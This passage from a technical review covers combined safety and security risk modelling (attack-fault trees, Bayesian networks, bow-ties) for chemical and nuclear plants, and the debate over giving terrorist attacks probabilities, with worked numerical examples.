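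Member states can ask for more. Italy's version of the law suggests that companies consider malicious acts and unauthorised entry in their internal emergency plans, but gives no further guidance. Germany's explicitly requires them to take account of interference by unauthorised people, alongside operational hazards and natural events such as floods. Similar plants in different countries may therefore have to treat attacks quite differently. A separate EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers the computer networks of larger chemical manufacturers.

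The process-safety standard IEC 61511 deals with attacks more directly, though only for safety instrumented systems. Since its 2016 edition, it has required companies to carry out a security risk assessment of each such system. The assessment must describe the threats, including deliberate attacks and human error, along with the likelihood and consequences of the resulting events and any further protection needed. Companies must then design the system to withstand these risks.

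The standard leaves the method of assessment to other documents and keeps the result separate from the system's reliability rating. An automatic shutdown at the second of the standard's four integrity levels should fail on fewer than one in 100 demands, but that figure covers only failures caused by faults, not those caused by intruders. A plant can comply by using a reliability figure for accidents and a rating of "low", "medium" or "high" for attacks, without putting the two on one scale.

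## Models that put failures and attacks in one calculation

A plant that estimates a failure rate for accidents and separately rates attacks as "medium" can overlook harm that requires both a random failure and an attack. For example, an intruder may get in only because an alarm happened to be broken. Accident models omit this case because they don't include intruders, and the nuclear industry's sabotage trees omit it because they exclude random failures. Since the late 2000s, researchers have been building models that include both.

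### Attack-fault trees

An attack-fault tree has one harmful event at the top and two kinds of basic event at the bottom: basic component failures, which happen by chance, and basic attack steps, which an attacker chooses to take. AND and OR gates connect the events, as in a fault tree. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives the example of a bank robber who needs a disabled alarm and an open vault. The alarm is disabled if he hacks it or if there is a power cut, which may be accidental or caused by him. The vault is open if he cracks it or if somebody left it open by mistake.

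Analysts give each failure a probability, because pumps and alarms break at rates that engineers can estimate from records. An attack step has no such rate, because the attacker chooses whether to take it. Analysts therefore usually record how much money, time or skill the step would take, which a security expert can judge without knowing who the attacker is.

The two kinds of number also combine differently. An attacker's costs add up at an AND gate, where he must complete every step, but at an OR gate he pays only for the cheapest option. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) points out that the probability at an OR gate depends on whether someone is choosing between the options. Suppose a system can fail in two ways, each with probability 0.1. If both are independent random faults, at least one occurs 19% of the time, but if both are attacks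 and the attacker can try only one, he succeeds 10% of the time.

Costs tell the owner what an attack would take, but not how many people would be willing to pay for it.

### An attacker who waits

In an invented example, a chemical store has two doors, each with an alarm that is out of order one night in ten, independently of the other. An intruder can get in unnoticed by forcing a door whose alarm is out of order, and forcing a door costs him £1,000. In the tree, an AND gate for each door joins "alarm out of order" to "intruder forces the door", and an OR gate joins the two doors.

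If he can't tell whether the alarms are working, he can force one door for £1,000 and succeed 10% of the time, or force both for £2,000 and succeed 19% of the time. But if each door has a light that goes out when its alarm fails, he can check the lights first, go home if both are on, and otherwise force a door whose light is off. He then succeeds on 19% of nights and never spends more than £1,000. If he comes back every night, and the alarms' condition each night is independent of other nights, he has about a 95% chance of finding a light off within two weeks.

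The watching intruder pays £1,000 for a successful entry, while one who forces a single door blindly pays an average of £10,000 per success. Varnado and Whitehead's assumption that random failures do not coincide with an attack is therefore reasonable for the blind intruder but wrong for the watching one. The owner could make entry ten times as expensive for the watching intruder by moving the lights indoors. An accident analyst would see no benefit in this change, because the alarms would break just as often.

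Comparing every plan by hand quickly becomes impractical. The intruder may see four combinations of working and broken alarms, and can respond to each in four ways (force neither door, the first, the second or both), which makes 4⁴ = 256 plans. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, whose own example has the same structure, finds the best ones with a Markov decision process, a standard model for situations that mix chance events with decisions. The analyst puts the events in order, so that everything the attacker can observe comes before the decision it might affect. A computer turns the sequence into a branching diagram and works backwards from the outcomes:

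- At a decision, it keeps the plans that include the attack step and those that don't, and adds the step's cost to the former.
- At a chance event, it averages the success probabilities of the branches, weighted by how likely each branch is. For cost it takes either the average or the highest figure.
- At every point, it deletes a plan if another is at least as likely to succeed and costs no more, and is better in one of these respects.

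Measuring cost by the highest value suits an attacker who makes one attempt on a fixed budget, while the average suits one who attacks many similar targets. With the highest cost, only two of the 256 plans remain: doing nothing and waiting for a dark light.

The method can also model attack steps that may fail. The analyst uses an AND gate to join each such step to a chance event that the attacker cannot see in advance.

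Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg tests it on a model of an oil pipeline that can leak with or without a cyberattack. The failure probabilities cover one year, and the attacker's cost is the time he spends. There are 2³¹ possible plans, more than two billion, of which four survive:

| Units of attack time | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21% |
| 346 | 0.40% |
| 541 | 5.4% |
| 546 | 100% |

In the second plan, the attacker prepares and then relies on a component failing by chance. An attacker who can afford 541 units would nearly always spend the other five.

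These figures describe what an attacker could achieve, but the model contains no estimate of how many attackers there are. If attackers carried out the last plan about once every 480 years, attacks would cause about as many leaks as accidents do, and at once every five years they would cause nearly 100 times as many.

### Conflicts, defences and automatic trees

Kolb and colleagues compared 14 kinds of model that cover both safety and security, trying where possible to represent the same house door in each. The door should be unlocked in case of fire and locked in case of burglars. They looked for four relations between safety and security:

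| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | One kind of protection relies on the other | A shutdown system prevents accidents only if nobody can reprogram it |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | A camera shows both leaks and intruders |
| Antagonism | A measure for one harms the other | The locked door |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | A fire blanket and a computer password |

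Only five of the 14 could represent all four. The simplest approach attaches an attack tree to a basic event in a fault tree. This covers attacks that cause failures, but it has no clear way to represent a failure that helps an attacker, as the dead alarm did at the chemical store. Attack-fault trees are among the five, though they need a somewhat artificial device to represent the locked door.

Kolb and colleagues' survey mainly criticizes researchers for merging existing safety and security models without adding anything designed for the interaction between safety and security. It found no new measures of this interaction, no studies of the trade-offs and no large case studies. The Markov method has since addressed the attacker's trade-off between cost and success, but not the householder's trade-off between protection from burglary and protection from fire.

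Attack-fault-defence trees add the owner's countermeasures. Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, explain them with a system that has four minimal cut sets, most of which mix failures with attack steps. One defence removes three of the four. Another only lengthens the fourth, which now also requires a component of the defence to fail. The number of cut sets a defence removes is a poor measure of its value, because removing the first three would achieve little if attackers nearly always used the fourth.

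The same team analysed a cloud service that the Argentine company Ascentio developed for controlling satellites. They listed 22 cut sets and found that six, including an insider attack, had no defence. One of the defences protects against software bugs and, together with a scanning tool, against attacks through a supplier's software. A safety team working alone would have counted only its protection against bugs.

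In *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) add a language for querying such trees. For instance, an engineer can ask whether two human errors are always enough to spoil a satellite's data, even with every defence switched on. They also discuss a system that stops electric-car chargers from overloading the power grid, and conclude that large attacks on that system are unlikely without an insider. Their model contains no probabilities, so it can show that a large attack needs an insider, but not that insiders are rare.

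Large trees take a long time to draw. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFT-GT, a set of programs that builds much of the tree automatically and can rebuild it whenever the system changes. A safety expert first draws the fault tree and marks the events that an attacker could also cause. The programs then list the software running on the system, look up its known weaknesses in public databases, and attach attack trees for the relevant ones. For a laboratory drone, the programs found 77 relevant weaknesses, and the largest tree had 1,845 nodes.

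The programs also need a rate for every attack step, which they calculate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System's estimate of how likely it is that somebody will exploit a given weakness. With a score of 10% over 30 days, the average wait for an attack is about 285 days. But the score covers exploitation anywhere in the world, and the owner wants to know about one drone. The paper also quotes a definition of the score that covers 12 months but uses 30 days in its formula, which makes every attack rate about 12 times higher than it would be with the 12-month window.

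Pekaric and colleagues therefore advise using the results only to compare versions of the same system. In their workshop, six of seven experts rated the approach relevant or very relevant. Only one called it applicable and six were neutral, but they answered that question before hearing how the programs combine the trees. One expert was reluctant to rely on the calculated figures because many successful attacks go unrecorded.

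### Bow-ties and Bayesian networks

Chemical engineers often draw a fault tree and an event tree as one diagram, called a bow-tie. The hazardous event, such as a leak, is in the middle, with its causes on the left, its possible consequences on the right, and safeguards on both sides. In 2018 Abdo and colleagues attached attack trees to the causes. As Kolb and colleagues describe the method, each cut set receives two likelihood levels, one for safety and one for security. Analysts therefore don't have to decide how many "medium" attacks equal one pump failure, but they also can't add the two levels together.

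A Bayesian network can combine failures and attacks in one calculation, provided that somebody supplies the probabilities. It is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from causes to effects and a table giving each fact's probability for every combination of its direct causes. A fault-tree gate is a special case in which the table contains only zeros and ones. When an analyst enters new evidence, a computer uses Bayes' theorem to update the other probabilities in the network. AI risk analysts have begun to use these networks too.

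Suppose a vessel has two pressure sensors and an automatic shutdown. In a given month, each of the three has a 1-in-100 chance of being out of order because of a fault. There is also a 1-in-2,000 chance that an intruder has disabled all three. The last column repeats the calculation with the chance of intrusion reduced to 1 in 20,000.

| What the operator has noticed | Probability of an intruder | Probability that the shutdown would fail | Probability of an intruder if ten times rarer |
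|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05% | 1% | 0.005% |
| One sensor is silent | 5% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Both sensors are silent | 83% | 84% | 33% |

An accident analyst working alone would treat two silent sensors as a coincidence and still expect the shutdown to work 99% of the time. With the joint model, the operator can see that the shutdown has probably failed too. But the last column shows that even with strong evidence, the answer depends on the analyst's initial estimate of how common intruders are.

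Khan, Yang and Song (2019), in *Probabilistic assessment of integrated safety and security related abnormal events*, apply a network of this kind to an oil storage tank, with process faults and terrorist threats among the causes. They found that when they updated the probability of an abnormal event with evidence, dependencies between accidental and deliberate causes changed the result significantly. This supports modelling the two together, since separate models would leave out these dependencies. But the analyst still has to supply the starting probability of an attack, and until evidence arrives, the ratio of accidents to attacks depends directly on it.

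### A reactor that hackers can reach

*Integrated management of safety and security barriers in chemical plants* (Yuan, Reniers and Yang, 2024), by a research group from Delft and Antwerp, gives more detailed calculations for a hypothetical reactor that makes a flammable, toxic liquid. The reactor has computer-controlled cooling, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. The researchers drew a bow-tie diagram with attack trees, including ten ways for hackers to interfere with the cooling or the shutdown, and converted it to a Bayesian network.

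Most of the failure probabilities came from reliability databases, accident records and earlier studies. For attacks, the calculation required estimates of the chance that an attempt succeeds and the number of attempts a year.

For the first, Yuan and colleagues estimated how long each route through the network would take attackers of four skill levels, which they assumed to be equally common. They compared these times with the average time the company needs to notice an intruder, using a reference value of 14 days. If a route takes *t* days, the attacker escapes detection with probability 14/(*t* + 14), which is a half for a 14-day route and a quarter for a 42-day one. They also allowed for attacks that get through but do no physical harm.

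Yuan and colleagues assumed an average of 1.22 attempted attacks a year, or one every 300 days, based on records from one large American organisation where severe cyber incidents recurred every 150 to 465 days. Those records grade incidents by the hours of work needed to fix them. An office network infected with malware can take weeks to clean up even if nobody tried to damage machinery, so attempts to make a reactor leak may be far rarer. If they occurred once in 30 years, the expected number of leaks from hacking would be about 37 times smaller, while the number from accidents would stay the same. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked incident data and that the attack rate is partly a matter of judgement.

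Some of their results depend less on this attack rate than others do. They measured the importance of each basic event by comparing the probability of a disaster if the event were certain with the probability if it were impossible. The failure of the relief valve scored 0.0207, about 50 times as much as the faults and attacks that could disable the shutdown. The valve protects against overpressure caused by accidents or attacks, and hackers can't operate it. A lower attack rate would weaken the case for maintaining the valve, but accidents alone would still be a reason to maintain it.

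They then compared 18 plans for maintenance and security against a limit on the frequency of a fireball. If only the average estimate had to meet the limit, the cheapest adequate plan was to service the relief valve every three months instead of every year. If the highest estimate had to meet it too, the plan also had to include repairing a known software weakness. The repair would cost €1.42 million, nearly all of it for 14 days of lost production. Whether to spend that money therefore depends on how cautious the manager is about an estimate that includes the assumed attack rate.

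### From a threat level to a yearly probability

*Dynamic and integrated safety and security barrier management* (Yuan, Reniers and Yang, 2025) adds intruders who damage the reactor by hand. It converts the API's five threat levels into yearly attack probabilities, using a scheme adapted from Landucci and colleagues.

The table applies the scheme to a plant with an expected life of 50 years. Yuan and colleagues estimate from the performance of fences, gates, cameras and guards that 5.6% of physical attacks would succeed. The last column combines their figures with an invented accident rate of one comparable event in 1,000 years.

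| Threat level | Rule | Yearly probability of an attack | Attacks as a share of harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 divided by plant life | 0.002 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 divided by plant life | 0.02 | 53% |
| 3 | Fixed | 0.1 | 85% |
| 4 | Fixed | 0.2 | 92% |
| 5 | Fixed | 0.6 | 97% |

Level 1 means little or no credible evidence of a threat, and level 2 means a low threat with few known adversaries. Two sensible experts could easily disagree about which applies, and the choice would determine whether attacks were a minor part of this plant's problem or more than half of it. Oddly, the first two rules also give a plant with an expected life of 10 years five times the yearly attack probability of a plant at the same threat level with an expected life of 50 years.

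Yuan and colleagues revise the figure each year in proportion to the number of terrorist attacks on facilities and infrastructure in Western Europe. In their demonstration, the plant starts with a probability of 0.002. After more than two decades of data, the figures for 2016 to 2020 are between 0.0027 and 0.0028, an increase of about 40% at most. Moving up one threat level would have multiplied the estimate by ten. Regional data can show whether attacks are becoming more common, but they provide little information about how often anyone will attack this particular plant.

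Physical attack ranks as the most important basic event in this version, but the ranking does not account for how rare attacks are, because it compares the case where an attack is certain with the case where it is impossible. The study's figures imply that a physical attack would succeed about once in 6,600 years.

The study also shows how a joint model can appear to determine how a budget should be split between safety and security. Yuan and colleagues entered five years of made-up data, in which hacking attempts rose from two in the first year to 11 in the last. Whenever the highest estimate for a fireball exceeded the limit, they chose the cheapest plan that would bring it back within the limit. Over four rounds, they allocated €26,000 to a camera system, €7.1 million to repairing software weaknesses and €102,000 to maintaining a shutdown valve. About 99% of the money went to security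 measures.

That percentage depends on the rising attack figures, which are only for demonstration. It also depends on the study's assumption that each software repair needs its own 14-day shutdown. Three repairs then cost €4.26 million, but they would cost only €1.46 million if the plant could do them all during one shutdown. The study also chose the limit, taking one from a European project on accidents and relaxing it somewhat because the total now included attacks.

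Nuclear analysts have tried to produce an attack probability that they can compare with the results of a PRA. *Risk Assessment for Nuclear Terrorism Probability* (2025) extends the Potential Facility Risk Index, a measure created for security. The calculation starts with a frequency from historical data on nuclear terrorism. This is adjusted for the target's attractiveness, using a standard procedure for weighting several criteria, and for adversaries' motivation, using data on people who became radicalised in the United States. For a hypothetical facility, the result is 0.00897 a year, or about once in 111 years.

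The figure has the same unit as an accident frequency but isn't necessarily as reliable. If 55 sites, roughly the number of American nuclear power stations, each had this probability, there would be an event about every two years on average. Serious attacks on nuclear plants have been far rarer, so the figure must include minor incidents, describe an unusually exposed site or be too high. To compare it with an accident frequency, analysts must also multiply it by the probability that an attack succeeds. The invented cooling plant overheats by accident 11 times in a million years, so attacks at this rate would cause overheating as often as accidents do if only about one in 800 succeeded.

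### Measures that help against both

A joint model can be useful even to analysts who reject attack probabilities, because some decisions don't require them. *Probabilistic evaluation of integrated safety–security protection plans for process facilities* uses a Bayesian network to compare protection plans by their cost and the damage they prevent. The plans include fireproofing, which limits the spread of a fire whatever started it, and video systems that detect movement. The study concludes that combining safety and security measures effectively reduces damage and keeps it from spreading.

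Suppose fireproofing a plant costs £50,000 a year and prevents £80,000 a year in losses from accidental fires (both figures are invented). The fireproofing is worth buying even if nobody attacks the plant, and any protection against arson is an additional benefit.

Video detection also costs £50,000 a year, but it helps only against intruders. If it prevents an average of £2 million of damage per attempted attack, it pays for itself when attempts occur more often than once in 40 years. The owner still has to estimate whether attempts are that frequent, because modelling the cameras and pumps in the same network does not provide that estimate.

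The network does help in deciding whether to buy both. An arsonist can do less damage to a fireproofed plant, so the cameras prevent less damage there. If they now save only £800,000 per attempt, they are worth buying only when attempts occur more often than once in 16 years. An owner who thinks an attack every 25 years is plausible should therefore buy the cameras for the unprotected plant but not for the fireproofed one. Separate safety and security teams could miss this, because each could justify its own purchase without noticing that the fireproofing reduces the value of the cameras.

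## Whether an attack can be given a probability

The owner of the fireproofed plant should buy cameras if intruders try to damage it more often than once in 16 years, but she doesn't know how often they will try. Risk analysts have argued for nearly twenty years about whether anyone can estimate this. Much of the argument took place in the United States, where the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created after the attacks of September 2001, had to divide money among thousands of possible targets and also prepare for natural disasters.

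### The formula and the case for it

DHS built much of its work on the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × loss if it succeeds

The three factors are called threat, vulnerability and consequence, where "threat" means the probability of an attack, not the attacker. Suppose a depot has a 2% chance of being attacked each year, one attack in four succeeds, and a successful attack costs £10 million. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.25 × £10 million = £50,000 a year. If accidents at the depot cost £100,000 a year, they outweigh attacks by two to one, which is a more direct answer than any other method gives.

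The formula works well for natural hazards. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), forecasters may have first used it in the nineteenth century, for floods on the Thames. The threat is the yearly chance of a given flow of water, the vulnerability is the chance that the flood defences fail, and the consequence is the damage. Hydrologists can estimate the threat from river records, and the flow does not depend on where the levee is weakest.

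*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell et al., 2010) defends assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks. Its central claim is that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from natural hazards or engineered systems. An intelligence analyst revises the probability of an attack after reading an intercepted message, just as an engineer revises the probability that a pump will fail after learning its age. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes the article's central claim to dispute it.

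Whether this is right depends partly on what a probability is. An appendix to a review of bioterrorism risk by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, contrasts two views. In the first, a probability is an objective chance, the limit that a frequency approaches over a long run of cases. An attack on one particular depot has no such run. In the second, a probability expresses a person's willingness to bet. Someone who would pay 2p, but not 3p, for a ticket worth £1 if the depot is attacked this year puts the probability of an attack between 2% and 3%.

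So Ezell and his colleagues are right in the second sense, and anyone can give an attack a probability. The objections are mostly about whether such a number helps someone decide what to protect.

### Factors that change together

Cox (2008) objects in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its three factors. Analysts usually estimate an average for each factor and multiply the averages, which gives the wrong answer if the factors rise and fall together.

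In an invented example, depot 1 takes deliveries on half of all days. On those days its gate is open and its tank is full, so an intruder succeeds 90% of the time and does £9 million of damage. On other days he succeeds 10% of the time and does £1 million of damage. At depot 2 he succeeds 60% of the time and does £5 million of damage, whatever the day.

| | Depot 1 | Depot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the averages | 0.5 × £5m = £2.5m | 0.6 × £5m = £3m |
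| True average loss if the intruder picks a day at random | £4.1m | £3m |
| Loss if he waits for a delivery | £8.1m | £3m |

Depot 1 is the more dangerous site even if the intruder knows nothing about deliveries, but the averages rank depot 2 first. An analyst can correct the ranking by treating delivery days separately. The last row is harder because the right figure depends on whether the intruder is watching.

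Cox also objects that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added together. Suppose two power lines supply a town and either can carry the whole load. Losing one line does no harm, so an analyst who scores the lines one at a time gives each a risk of zero, even though an attacker could black out the town by cutting both. Fault trees can handle this case because the two lines form a cut set.

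### Attackers who respond to the analysis

Unlike a pump, an attacker might read the risk assessment and act on it. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are too likely to fail, and carries out the third. The attacks that the experts ranked as most likely now have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure of his own judgement, tries whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, including one drawn at random.

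Keeping the assessment secret would prevent both problems, but it would not help with Brown and Cox's main example, in which the attacker learns something the defender doesn't know.

The attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A succeeds with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend her whole budget on one plan, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the deaths from either attack to 200,000. Her defences reduce the deaths but do not change the chance of success, and the attacker cares only about success.

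If he must choose on these figures alone, he picks B. She should then spend the whole budget on B, which saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 if she splits it.

Now suppose he can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and uses it. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, and tries A instead, which succeeds three times in ten. Defending only B still saves 540,000 lives. Splitting the defence saves

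0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

so she should split it. Neither the plans nor the defences have changed, and the defender has learned nothing new about either plan. The best defence is different only because the attacker can do some research.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can investigate both plans and uses A if both would work. The table gives the expected deaths in all three cases.

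| What the attacker can find out | Defend A only | Defend B only | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

They describe the third case as having the lowest risk, because the attacker gives up if neither plan would work, which lowers the chance of an attempt from 100% to 72%. But every attempt now succeeds, so this attacker can be more dangerous despite making fewer attempts. Without defences, the expected deaths would be 720,000, compared with 600,000 for an attacker who can find out nothing.

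The defender could also give a probability to the attacker's research, so the example doesn't show that attacks can't have probabilities. If she considers only the first two rows and thinks there is a chance *r* that he can test plan B, defending B alone leaves 60,000 + 120,000*r* expected deaths and splitting leaves 120,000 + 24,000*r*. Splitting is better when *r* is above 0.625. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model the attacker's future information, but complain that in practice analysts don't. The example is therefore a strong argument against estimates in which an expert states how likely each attack is and nobody asks what the attacker could learn first.

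### Records that point the wrong way

Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invent a history of about 2,100 attacks of two types, some carried out by elite attackers and the rest by ordinary ones.

| | Type A: successes | Type B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
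| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group of attackers succeeds more often with type B than with type A. Type A has the higher success rate in the bottom row, by a factor of four, only because the elite attackers have nearly always used it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen her defences against type A. If this pushed everyone to type B, and each group kept its success rate with type B, the share of all attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%.

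The reversal, called Simpson's paradox, can also occur in data about machines, but pumps do not switch groups when an engineer acts on the figures. The 91% in the example rests on only 11 attacks, and Brown and Cox do not explain why elite attackers who know that type B is easier have hardly ever used it. Perhaps type A does more damage, in which case defending against it might be right. But Brown and Cox need only one possible case to show that the formula's three factors are not always enough to predict what a defence will do.

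They are less convincing on expert judgement. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasts for the claim that experts tend to do slightly worse than random guessing. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, which began in 2011, some people consistently did much better than random guessing on questions about the next few months. But the tournaments offered frequent questions and quick feedback, which analysts of attacks on chemical plants don't get.

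*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox's reply to Ezell, gives a better example. Ezell had pointed to a US military research project for predicting political crises, whose targets included 80% accuracy. Sean O'Brien found in an evaluation that simple models came close to the targets by relying on a few general facts, such as population size, and on whether a crisis was already under way. A model that only projects the recent past forward misses every new crisis, and new events are what the operators of a plant that has never been attacked need to know about.

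### The bioterrorism assessment

The dispute had practical consequences in 2008, when a National Research Council committee reviewed the first US assessment of bioterrorism risk, which the Department of Homeland Security had completed in 2006. The assessment covered 28 biological agents and used a long event tree, with intelligence analysts supplying the probabilities of the terrorists' choices.

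The committee's main objection, in the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, was that the tree treated those choices as random events. The probability of choosing an agent did not depend on how much damage the agent would do, though a terrorist would presumably take that into account. The committee thought the probability of an adversary's choice should be an output of the analysis, not an input, and advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. The committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, and four other scientists repeated the criticism in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), which also mentions needless complexity.

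Parnell and two colleagues at the US Military Academy then built a model in which the defender acts first, the attacker sees this and chooses an action, and the defender responds. Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009) quotes Parnell as concluding that treating adversaries' decisions as uncertain hazards can give a different risk ranking and may underestimate the risk.

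An invented example shows how an attacker's choice can change both the ranking of attacks and the expected number of deaths. Experts give attack X a probability of 80% and attack Y 20%, and expect X to kill 100 people and Y to kill 300. In an event tree, X contributes 80 expected deaths and Y contributes 60, so X ranks first and the total is 140. An attacker who knows these figures and wants to kill as many people as possible always chooses Y. Y then ranks first, X contributes no expected deaths, and the total rises to 300.

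The change in ranking is a useful warning. The higher total is less informative, because it follows from assuming that the attacker always finds the worst outcome. An average of several outcomes can't exceed the worst of them, so this assumption can't produce a lower estimate than averaging the same figures.

DHS (2008) disputed this assumption in its response to a draft of the committee's report. It argued that the US government had modelled such attacks for a decade and still couldn't always predict their consequences, so it was unrealistic to suppose that terrorists would know which choices did most harm. A realistic model would have to include what terrorists believe about the consequences, and DHS had no data on this. DHS also denied that it had ignored the adversary's intelligence. It said that its analysts had considered terrorists' goals when they gave their probabilities, and that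 one committee member had agreed in a meeting that they could do so.

DHS added that a simpler method, which it had run alongside the event tree, confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This agreement supports the arithmetic more than the probabilities if both methods drew on the same analysts' opinions. Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had also polled specialists in risk and decision analysis, and DHS attached their letter to its response. From the poll and a literature review, DHS concluded that using elicited attack probabilities was at worst scientifically debatable and was no reason to discard the assessment.

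DHS had good reason to doubt that attackers know everything. But even a carefully chosen fixed probability can't show where attackers will go when the defences change, and DHS needed to know that to spend its money well. Brown and Cox add in their reply that an analyst can account for what terrorists know only if the analyst knows it too.

### A good framework and a poor calculator

The National Research Council's 2010 review accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, and called this a suitable framework for breaking a problem into parts. It rejected multiplying them to calculate terrorism risk, because the three factors aren't independent and a choice that affects one feeds back into the others. The earlier dispute had tended to treat the framework and the calculation as a single claim. Analysts could in principle handle the dependence with conditional probabilities,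 as with the depot's delivery days, but the committee saw no equally simple way to represent the feedback.

The review also describes what happened when DHS staff calculated anyway. They showed the committee a made-up case in which security improvements in part of Chicago changed an index from 52.48 to 68.78, and described this as a 31.06 per cent decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell what had decreased by 31 per cent. If each index value could be wrong by 20 per cent either way, the true value of the first could be higher than that of the second.

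The National Research Council reports that for some grants, the Federal Emergency Management Agency halved the weight it gave to threat, from 0.20 to 0.10, so that its priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers. This is sensible when nobody trusts the threat estimate, but it does not make the estimate more accurate, and no evidence about attackers favours a weight of 0.10 over 0.05.

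The National Academies have not abandoned probabilities since then. Their 2023 report *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* describes probabilistic risk analysis as a structure that gives quantitative results, and warns that these results can contain large uncertainties and depend on the assumptions behind them.

### Methods that start from an attempt

An analyst who doesn't trust attack probabilities can leave out the first factor and estimate only conditional risk, the expected loss if somebody attempts an attack. At the first depot this is 0.25 × £10 million = £2.5 million per attempt. The 2008 committee moved in this direction by proposing to drop the two event-tree stages that covered how often terrorists would attack and whether they would attack more than once.

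An owner can use conditional risk to compare one attack with another, provided she remembers that the worst attack may be one that nobody tries. She can't use it to compare attacks with other risks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, criticised a government assessment that concentrated on what attackers could do on these grounds, arguing that it gave no indication of how worried the country should be about bioterrorism relative to other threats. The 2006 bioterrorism assessment had a related limitation, because DHS scaled its figures so that all bioterrorism risk added up to 100. The figures therefore show each agent's share of the total but not whether the total is large.

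Planners who defend against a stated threat, as the nuclear industry does with its design basis threat, decide which attackers their defences should defeat instead of estimating the probability of an attack.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

In an attacker-defender game, the analyst works out how the attacker would respond to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the least damage. The National Academies review proposed a version with three steps: the defender makes visible investments, the attacker chooses the attack that would then do the most harm, and the defender uses those investments to limit the damage.

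Brown and Cox's plans can illustrate this with one change. Suppose the attacker can't do research but can see the defences, and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender puts everything into B, he switches to A, with 300,000 expected deaths. If she puts everything into A, he uses B, with 600,000. If she splits the budget, B is still his better plan, but expected deaths are only 120,000. She should therefore split it, even though B was twice as likely to succeed.

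The 2008 committee called its model very conservative and considered this good management. It also noted that an attacker with some other aim would do less damage than the model predicts. This partly answers DHS's point about ignorant attackers, since their mistakes can only help a defender who has prepared for the worst. But that defender may have spent a lot of money preparing for an attack that no real group would think of. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, relax the assumption that the defender knows what attackers want. In their game, the defender divides defences among ten American urban areas while unsure how much the attacker values each feature of a target and unaware of some features that matter to him.

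Adversarial risk analysis treats the attacker as someone who makes choices, but does not assume that both sides know the same things. Banks, Gallego and colleagues describe the method in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*. The analyst states her beliefs about the opponent's aims, abilities, opinions and way of reasoning, then works through the decision from his side. Because she is uncertain about all of these, she gets a probability for each action he might take instead of a single prediction.

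In Brown and Cox's original example, suppose the defender thinks there is a 50% chance that the attacker can find out nothing and a 50% chance that he can test plan B. He then uses A with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% and B with probability 80%. She should defend only B, because that leaves 120,000 expected deaths, while splitting the defense between A and B leaves 132,000.

If the analyst also includes the attacker's option of not attacking, the method can produce a probability that an attack happens. She then has to estimate how many hostile groups exist, what they want and what they can afford. This helps because evidence on these questions is easier to find than evidence on the overall likelihood of an attack, but multiplying several uncertain estimates may still give a very uncertain result.

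Brown and Cox recommend robust choice. The analyst lists the probabilities consistent with what she knows, finds each defence's worst result across the list, and picks the defence whose worst result is least bad. In their example, the worst results are 612,000 deaths for defending A, 342,000 for defending B and 144,000 for splitting. Robust choice therefore favours splitting, while the defender in the previous example, who gave the attacker's research a probability, preferred to defend B.

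Robust choice works less well when the number of attacks is uncertain. If an owner thinks there will be between zero and one attempt a year, the worst case is always one, so she plans as if that were the true rate. The top of her range then determines how much weight attacks get relative to accidents. If she raised it to two a year just to be safe, that weight would double.

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other methods to the same examples of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. Using the same examples separates the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

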